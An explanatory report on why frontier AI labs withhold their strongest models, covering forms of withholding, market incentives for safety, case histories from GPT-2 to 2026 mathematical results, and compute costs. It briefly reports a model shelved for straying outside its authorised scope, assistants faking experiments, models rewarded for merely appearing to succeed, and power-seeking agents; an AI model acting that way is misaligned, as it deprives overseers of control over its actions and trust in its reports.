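# Why Frontier AI Labs Might Withhold Their Strongest Models from Public Release

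## What withholding a model means, and the market argument it bears on

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Under general release, any paying customer can use a lab's model in an app or through an API (a programming interface that the lab bills by use). Withholding a model means keeping a finished, usable model from general release, temporarily or permanently. The lab's own staff usually keep using a withheld model, so the best model inside a company can be months ahead of the best one on sale, a lead called the internal-public gap.

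A lab can withhold a model without keeping it secret, by announcing it and publishing its scores but letting nobody outside use it. Withholding also differs from internal deployment, which means only that a lab uses a model for its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic can connect to its own private code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code to customers, so it deploys the tool internally without withholding it.

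Withholding the strongest model matters to people outside the company partly because it limits the market's influence on safety. Many people expect commerce to keep AI well behaved because they think nobody will pay for a model that misbehaves, but customers can't refuse to pay for a model they aren't offered.

### From training to release

Building a model takes compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which is very capable but awkward to use because it may respond to a question with something other than an answer.

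The lab then trains the base model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. For GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported in its launch post that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that human feedback did not raise its exam scores. But after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. A lab can therefore keep improving one base model for months, and it has some freedom in deciding when to call the result finished.

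Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Every answer takes chip time, and "reasoning" systems take more because they work through intermediate steps before replying. A chip answering customers cannot train the next model at the same time, so inference for the public competes with a lab's other uses of its compute.

Staff normally get the model before anyone else. OpenAI's employees used GPT-4 in support, sales, content moderation and programming before the launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lab can use a model internally at any stage of its safety development, including before it adds the restrictions that customers will meet. Safety testing overlaps with staff use and feeds back into training. OpenAI had more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, try to make GPT-4 misbehave. It then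 collected more training data to address the weaknesses they found, for instance to make the model better at refusing requests to synthesise dangerous chemicals.

OpenAI also released GPT-4 in steps. In March 2023, ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access with a usage cap, while developers had to join a waiting list for the API. OpenAI said it would adjust the cap based on demand and expected to be short of capacity.

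A lab can stop at any point on this path. If it stops after pretraining, it has a base model that few customers would want but that it can train further later. If it stops once staff have begun to use the model, its employees have a working tool that nobody else has. It may stop after safety testing because of what the testers found, and it may still publish a system card (its report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks). If it stops at limited release, a few selected outsiders have access to the model.

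### Five forms of withholding

What the public gets in the meantime, or instead, depends on which form of withholding the lab chooses.

- Delay: everyone gets the model, but later than the lab could have offered it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) has the example of an OpenAI model with gold-medal skill in olympiad mathematics, whose release was still months away.
- Limited release: only outsiders whom the lab selects can use the model. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI worked with a single partner on image input, and everyone else got text only.
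- Release of a smaller or distilled version: the public gets a weaker relative of the strongest model. In February 2019 OpenAI published a much smaller GPT-2 in place of the full one.
- Release of the same model with stronger safeguards: customers get a version that refuses harmful requests, with filters on top. For their own research, labs often use what Kwon and Casper describe as "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.
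- Permanent internal use: no outsider ever gets the model. Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced a single product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that everything it builds on the way there will very likely stay inside the company.

Distillation, which gives the third item its name, means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires part of the other's ability. A lab can have its strongest model answer a large number of questions and then train a smaller model to produce similar answers. The smaller model needs less compute for each reply, so it is cheaper to sell. A competitor that buys access to the strong model can collect its answers in the same way, and that gives a lab one reason to keep the strong model off the market. (The small GPT-2 was simply a smaller model, and distillation played no part in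 it.)

Labs can combine these forms, and outsiders often cannot tell which one a lab is using. A delay looks like permanent internal use until the model is released. Regular delays can also keep the public from ever having a lab's best model, even if every model is eventually released. This happens, for example, when a lab releases each model six months after its staff start using it and they already have a better one by then.

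### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known early case. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It said it feared that people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released versions with 124 million parameters that month, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, while four research organisations studied the full model under agreement. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the policy a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is consistent with either view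 of the policy. With GPT-4 the interval was shorter and the stakes more commercial. Training finished in August 2022, and sales began on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it spent six months of that interval aligning the model, and Stix and colleagues count the same six months as a time when GPT-4 was available only inside the company. ChatGPT came out during the interval, on 30 November 2022, running on an older model. OpenAI also released the two models differently. It published GPT-2's weights (its parameters, as files that anyone can copy), which it could not take back, but offered GPT-4 as a paid service that it could cap, monitor or end.

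### The market argument

AI labs earn money from customers who want to get work done. Those customers will pay less or go to a rival if a model lies about what it did, ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files. These failures matter more as models become more capable. A chatbot that invents a fact may waste a few minutes of its user's time, whereas an agent with access to a firm's code and bank accounts can do serious damage, so firms will give that access only to a model they trust. The most valuable uses of AI therefore require the most reliable behaviour, and a lab that wants revenue has to learn how to produce it, whether or not anyone there worries about AI risk.

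Lawsuits, regulators and bad press add to this pressure. It falls on a lab's strongest model, where it matters most, because the lab competes by selling that model. Millions of people outside the lab then try it on tasks the lab never thought of, and they have no reason to soften their criticism.

People who worry about AI accept part of this. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), grants that some degree of alignment (a model doing what its makers and users intend) seems a significant constraint on whether AI is useful and sells. He worries that this degree won't be enough. He thinks it will be much easier to build capable agents that end up seeking power in unintended ways than ones that don't, and that people will use the flawed ones anyway, given what they believe and what they stand to gain.

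Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has put the commercial side into a formal model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms; the running example is travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it also causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency bears the loss. In slightly simplified notation, the firm's cost per unit of output is

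c = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how much the remaining safety errors can add, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β (greater than zero) governs how fast the errors shrink as N grows. The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, the firms can add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for consumers. The provider's profit is

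access fees − inference costs − safety investment

The provider in this model loses nothing directly when an accident happens. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the firms money and the provider recovers part of that saving through a higher negotiated fee. Because it recovers only part, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry's profit or for market welfare. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than the industry's joint profit would justify. The analysis therefore supports the direction of the market argument but leaves its strength in doubt. It covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

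The market argument has other weaknesses even when every model is on sale. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. Buyers will not pay less for a risky product if they cannot see the risk. They can learn from failures, but that is a poor method if a failure is irreversible. When customers cannot check a model's work, they may also reward it for only appearing to do what they asked. A defender of the market argument can answer that liability and regulation address some of these problems, and that commercial pressure towards good behaviour is worth having even if it is incomplete.

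Withholding raises a separate difficulty because the argument assumes, usually without stating it, that the most capable model is on sale. In Tsoy's equation, labs are rewarded for safety through access fees. A model that nobody outside the lab can use earns no fees, so safety spending on it pays off only through the lab's own use.

Internal use gives a lab some reason to care about safety and reliability, since its researchers can lose weeks if their AI assistant fakes an experiment. Stix and colleagues nevertheless judge the incentives to be weaker for internal deployment than for sale, because a sold model puts the lab's reputation and revenue at risk. They add that safeguards often reduce capability, which gives a lab a motive to loosen them for its own staff. Kwon and Casper note that external use produces user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors,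 whether or not the company cooperates. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

How far the market argument applies depends on how the lab withholds the model. If the lab delays release, customers still judge the model, though perhaps after its successor is already in use inside the lab. In a limited release, only a few users chosen by the lab can judge it. When the lab releases a smaller or distilled version, the whole market can judge that version, but customers who find it honest learn only indirectly about the larger model. If the lab sells the same model with stronger safeguards, the public tests the guarded version while staff may be using an unguarded one. If the model stays in internal use permanently, customers never judge it, and the pressure to make it behave has to come from the lab's own needs, its staff and any rules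 that apply to models that are not for sale.

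## Which models labs have kept back, and how far ahead they were

### The olympiad models of 2025

In July 2025 two labs revealed models well ahead of anything on sale, with results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The Olympiad sets six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and that year a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. On 19 July Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI arranged the marking itself, and three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently before agreeing on the scores.

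Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had also solved five problems and scored 35. The model ran in a mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The olympiad's coordinators marked its answers by the criteria they used for the students, so DeepMind's score was official, unlike OpenAI's.

Neither lab sold the model that earned the score. Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, was a different model, and AI Frontiers cited the two models as evidence that labs increasingly keep systems considerably ahead of their public ones. DeepMind promised its model to trusted testers first and later to subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan. On 1 August those subscribers got a faster variant of Deep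 Think, which performed at bronze level on the same six problems in Google's own tests. A small group of mathematicians and academics got the full version.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, gave the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems to the leading publicly available models. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

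Part of that 22-point gap closed within days, without a new model release. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems when they used a procedure that generated many attempts, checked them for errors and sent the promising ones back for repair. They judged the proofs themselves, and in their first version they gave the model hints on some problems, so this is weaker evidence than an official mark. Still, it suggests that some of the labs' lead came from using more compute on each problem. The first comparable score from a model that anyone could download came about four months later, in November 2025, when a rival Chinese lab, DeepSeek, published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported solving five of the same six problems. Solutions had been online for four months by then, which makes that result a little less impressive too.

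### Mathematics from unreleased models in 2026

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so mathematics is an unusually good way to judge withheld models. Labs often used it to demonstrate such models in 2026.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had improved a result about the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Nobody had proved this, but mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those zeros are on the line. Anthropic said the model had raised that figure to 67.2%.

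The paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, has Claude as its only listed author. Let N(T, 2T) be the number of zeros at heights between T and 2T, and N₀*(T, 2T) the number of distinct ones on the critical line. The main theorem is

lim inf (T → ∞) N₀*(T, 2T) / N(T, 2T) ≥ 2/3

For large enough T, the share of zeros on the line never falls noticeably below two thirds. A refinement of the argument raises the two thirds to 0.6725.

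Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. His later messages were mostly encouragement. One transcript, Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), covers three and a half hours of a single copy's work on the night of 3 August. That copy found that the approach in its instructions did not work, and it used the same mathematical object in a different way.

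Anthropic had the proof checked more thoroughly than labs usually check a benchmark score. Two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and another employee also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called the contribution genuinely interesting. He also saw no way to get from these methods to the hypothesis, because even a bound of 100% would allow a few stray zeros, which would make up 0% of the infinite total.

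OpenAI also reported mathematical results from a model it had not yet released. On 1 August 2026, according to dated quotations in LifeArchitect's *GPT 6*, it credited them to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, so outsiders could try it within two months. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed new results from it in areas including coding theory, lattice cryptography and high-dimensional geometry.

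In September, OpenAI said that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The original problem asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on breakdown in related fluid equations the same day as OpenAI's announcement. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the claim, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. In November, Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture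 as the only Millennium Prize Problem to have been solved.

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He did not write a conventional paper, because a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, so he did not take the route that Maynard had judged hopeless in August.

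Lean can check that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Reviewers therefore had to check both the statement and the proof, and they did so quickly. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both on 21 November. They ran several independent checking programs, some of which have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the statement matches the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The certified proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet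 L-functions, though not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

There is strong evidence that the proof is correct but much less understanding of why it works. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered the parts that Claude supplied. The code is also far too long for anyone to settle the matter by reading it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

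The Riemann proof is hard to place in the history of withheld models, even if the mathematics is sound. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude Alpöge had used. He worked with it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Anthropic was selling strong models throughout that time. The proof is evidence of what Claude can do with an expert guiding it, but not of an internal-public gap unless the model was unavailable to customers.

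### Four withheld models

The record is clearer for four other models from 2026. In the table, outside access begins when selected organisations other than safety testers first use a model.

| Model | First known internal use | First outside access | General release | Reason for holding it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By March 2026 | April 2026 | None under this name | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
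| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026, in the days after launch | Cyber capability; OpenAI first strengthened its safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | None known | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | By August 2026 | None known | None known | Safety concerns |

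The dates given for first internal use are the latest possible, because a model has usually been running for some time before outsiders learn of it. The date for Mythos Preview is the month when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version. The date for GPT-6 Astra is the day OpenAI credited the mathematics to it, so the delay before the first outside access was at least five weeks.

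GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the four models that went from internal use to general release. OpenAI judged that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, scheduled access for selected organisations on the first day and for paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Safety concerns delayed the release for weeks but did not prevent it.

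*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, and later put a successor to Astra on general sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra never having reached customers. It is hard to say how much the public lost by skipping a version. If the successor was better and arrived soon afterwards, customers lost a few weeks. But people who wanted to know how a model that strays outside its instructions behaves in ordinary use lost the chance to find out.

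"Model 2" is the least visible of the four, since its name is only a label. In the same month, Anthropic had an "unreleased research version of Claude" working on the zeta function. Outsiders can't tell from the labels alone whether these were the same model, or whether either was later sold under a product name.

### The gap in months

The simplest way to measure a lab's lead is to count the time between a model's internal use and its general release. Estimates differ, partly because people start counting at different points.

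Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a delay of uncertain length. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the model's training had taken place nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The delay was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine if he meant the October one. He also didn't specify whether "training" ended with pretraining or with post-training, which can end months apart.

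As a rule of thumb, some observers have put labs' internal models about six months ahead of their public ones. Others object that the lead is generally smaller, and that a lead on one benchmark doesn't reliably indicate a lead on others. They point to the olympiad model, which excelled at mathematics but which OpenAI's staff may not have much wanted to use for everyday work. Newer internal models can be more capable but less polished, and a model that no employee prefers to the public one gives the lab little practical advantage.

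Whether the delay has grown is also in dispute. In early 2025, sceptics held that delays had so far stayed flat or shortened. Later that year, after the olympiad results, AI Frontiers argued that labs were holding back more. There are too few cases, with starting dates too uncertain, to establish a trend either way. GPT-2 reached full release nine months after its announcement, and GPT-4 went on sale seven months after its training finished. OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra at least five weeks before outsiders did, and possibly several times as long. Mythos Preview had no general release.

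The argument matters less than it seems, because a constant delay can hide a growing lead. Roughly,

capability lead = rate of progress × delay

If AI research goes twice as fast, a lab that always waits three months to release a model will be twice as far ahead of its customers when it does. OpenAI's research seems to have sped up, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* cites a footnote in which the company describes a steep acceleration in 2026 on its main internal measure of progress. OpenAI attributed most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation.

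### The gap in capability

That internal measure is log-perplexity. OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Labs normally treat such figures as trade secrets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. He did so because he wants labs to agree on common limits, defined partly by log-perplexity, that they will not cross until they are better at monitoring their models.

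A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score a base model, a lab gives it text that was not in the training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the score is

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

This average, L, is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e^L. Lower values mean better prediction. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have L = 0, but no model can reach that because text is not fully predictable.

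The next table converts Pachocki's figures, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column, e^(−L), is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
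| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a text. On a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 gives the actual text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does, because the difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 15 in the exponent.

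The chart includes an internal model as well as released ones. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, the newest model on sale, and then a further gap to the next internal model. Pachocki writes of the 0.68–0.70 range as still to come. Assuming GPT-6.2 is near 0.76, the internal model's lead is therefore probably less than 0.06, smaller than the 0.08 step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That isn't reassuring, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a large one for users.

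Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that after the upgrade to this model, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. If the model OpenAI credited on 1 August was the internal Astra, OpenAI's staff had seen these results at least a month before customers could use the same model.

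The chart has serious limits as a measure of the gap. Pachocki lists several himself, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes at length. The most important one here is that perplexity doesn't capture anything a lab does after pretraining. Reasoning through intermediate steps, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they are almost three years apart and nobody would call them equally capable. OpenAI's olympiad model came between those two models, so a chart like this one would probably have shown little of its 22-point lead over the public models.

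The data have problems too. The scores come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*), and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2. OpenAI admits that there is little held-out text. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

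The tokens may also have changed. OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, the same total loss falls on fewer tokens and the average rises, even for a model that predicts the text equally well. Some real progress after GPT-4 could have disappeared from the curve in this way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and so does not depend on the tokenizer:

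bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Microsoft could measure MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's scale because it had access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer. Others will need a shared test to compare labs.

A single number cannot show which abilities a hidden model has. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects the next set to include some that OpenAI may not be testing for. The number also doesn't account for price. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Customers may care more about the savings than the higher score.

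### Models that nobody mentions

All these estimates rest on models that somebody chose to talk about. Labs announced their mathematical results because they were impressive and outsiders could check them, and GPT-6.1 Astra became known through the press. A withheld model that is merely good, or that a lab would find embarrassing to discuss, would not become known in either way, so the known cases are a minimum count. They probably also make hidden models look more specialized in mathematics than they are, because a lab can show off a proof without revealing much about how it built the model, but would rather keep a lead in designing AI models secret.

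Anthropic has not published a curve like OpenAI's. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be one reason, because the company has just gone public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains equivalent numbers, though he says he has no inside knowledge.

Anthropic may have finished Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it back. In mid-2024 the company said it would release the model, the largest of its generation, later that year. It did not, and it removed the promise from its model page. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two accounts of what happened. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, in an article about labs' disappointment with their recent large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model,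 that it performed well, and that the company was using it internally to generate training data for an improved version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

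## The cost of serving the strongest model

If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic finished a strong model and then sold a smaller one. The most ordinary reason for a lab to do that is cost. Serving a very large model takes chips that the lab could use for research, and customers may not pay enough to make up for the lost research.

### What an answer costs

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips run a calculation through the model's parameters. The parameters have to sit in the chips' memory while the model runs, so a very large model occupies many chips even when only one person is using it. The lab pays for those chips by the hour. Roughly,

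cost per token = (number of chips × hourly cost of a chip) / tokens the chips produce per hour

cost of a task = cost per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

A hypothetical model that occupies 64 chips at $3 an hour each costs $192 an hour to run. If customers keep the chips busy producing 10 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost the lab $19.20, and a 500-token reply costs about one cent. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the reply costs about 39 cents. If it makes ten such attempts and picks the best, the reply costs almost $4.

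A larger model needs more chips and more calculation per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves calculation but not memory. Low demand also raises the cost per token. If customers of the model above want only a tenth as many tokens, the chips are mostly idle and a million tokens cost $192. A very expensive model can stay expensive to serve because its high price drives away the customers whose use would lower the cost.

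Faster responses cost more to serve because chips can work on many requests at once only by making each customer wait longer. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists OpenAI's prices for its strongest model. Customers who send requests in bulk and wait for the results pay half the standard price, and those who want fast answers pay double. The fastest mode costs three times the standard price, rising to six times the standard price in March 2027.

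Reasoning and repeated attempts can affect the cost of a task more than the price per token does. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have the same standard token prices, but their costs differed widely on the standard set of tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), while TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $26.54 for Fable, which scored 65 to Astra's 62. Most of the cost difference must come from the number of tokens each model uses.

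Parallel attempts are harder to see from outside. OpenAI charged ten times as much for o1-pro as for o1, an earlier reasoning model, and someone replying in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog guessed that o1-pro used ten times the compute, for instance by making ten attempts and taking the most common answer. That guess is based on price, which may include a large profit. The olympiad results lend it some support, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better once outsiders let it make many attempts and check them. A lab that sells such performance also has to pay for the failed attempts.

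### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its price as $75 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $150 per million output tokens (the text the model writes), compared with $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1 and $2.50 and $10 for its GPT-4o.

At first, only developers and subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan could use GPT-4.5. In a statement quoted by TechPowerUp, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a giant, expensive model" and said the company had wanted to give it to $20-a-month subscribers on the same day but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. Those subscribers would have to wait until OpenAI added tens of thousands of GPUs the following week.

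OpenAI was already unsure whether to keep selling GPT-4.5 to developers. In April it announced that they would lose access on 14 July, according to a TechCrunch story carried by Ammon News. The day it made that announcement, it also launched GPT-4.1 as a cheaper replacement, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. VentureBeat collected reactions from X, where some developers and enthusiasts described GPT-4.5 as a daily tool and one user asked what its purpose had been.

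The chip shortage explains GPT-4.5's high price and its delay for cheaper plans, but it did not stop OpenAI from selling the model. OpenAI launched it while short of chips and withdrew it from the API months later, when it had a much cheaper model to offer. GPT-4.5 is also an imperfect example of a lab's strongest model because, although it was OpenAI's largest, it did not reason before answering and scored below the best models on several benchmarks.

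### Prices and limits in November 2026

The strongest models on sale in November 2026 cost far less per token than GPT-4.5 did.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $75 / $150 | Developers; at first only the $200 ChatGPT plan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Any paying developer or firm |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Verified organisations, mainly in cybersecurity and life sciences |
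| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | Developers and most paid ChatGPT plans |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | Developers and most paid ChatGPT plans |

Anthropic and OpenAI had both just cut their prices by a fifth. Fable 5.1 had cost $10 and $50, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports the same percentage cut for OpenAI's top model.

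Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so a lab cannot ration their use by price and sets caps instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the cap on a $200 plan allows about $2,500 of use a month at API prices. That is roughly 60 million output tokens. Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch announcement did not list the free plan among those with access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

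Parekh contrasts these caps with a research run inside Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, ten times what a subscriber on the $200 plan could get in that time. However, a firm can buy tokens through the API without a subscriber's cap. At $40 per million, 31 million output tokens cost about $1,250, plus a charge for input tokens. Even at $125 per million, the price of Mythos Preview, they cost about $3,900. Many companies could afford that for an important problem, but they could not buy the unreleased model that Anthropic used.

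Serving cost cannot explain why Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to selected organisations. Anthropic describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and charges the same price for both. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

### How labs divide their compute

Public estimates put serving at roughly a quarter to under half of a lab's compute spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference (about 31% of the total) and $1 billion on research compute, a cost spread over several years. Epoch also estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and basic research.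 A lab can expand or cut most of this work by degrees, so it can use chips freed from serving customers without waiting for the next big training run.

Anthropic's figures are newer and come from the company's own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public, which it filed on 26 October. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate how Anthropic divided its compute in the first half of each year.

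| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Share spent on paying customers | At most 44% | At most 27% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion |

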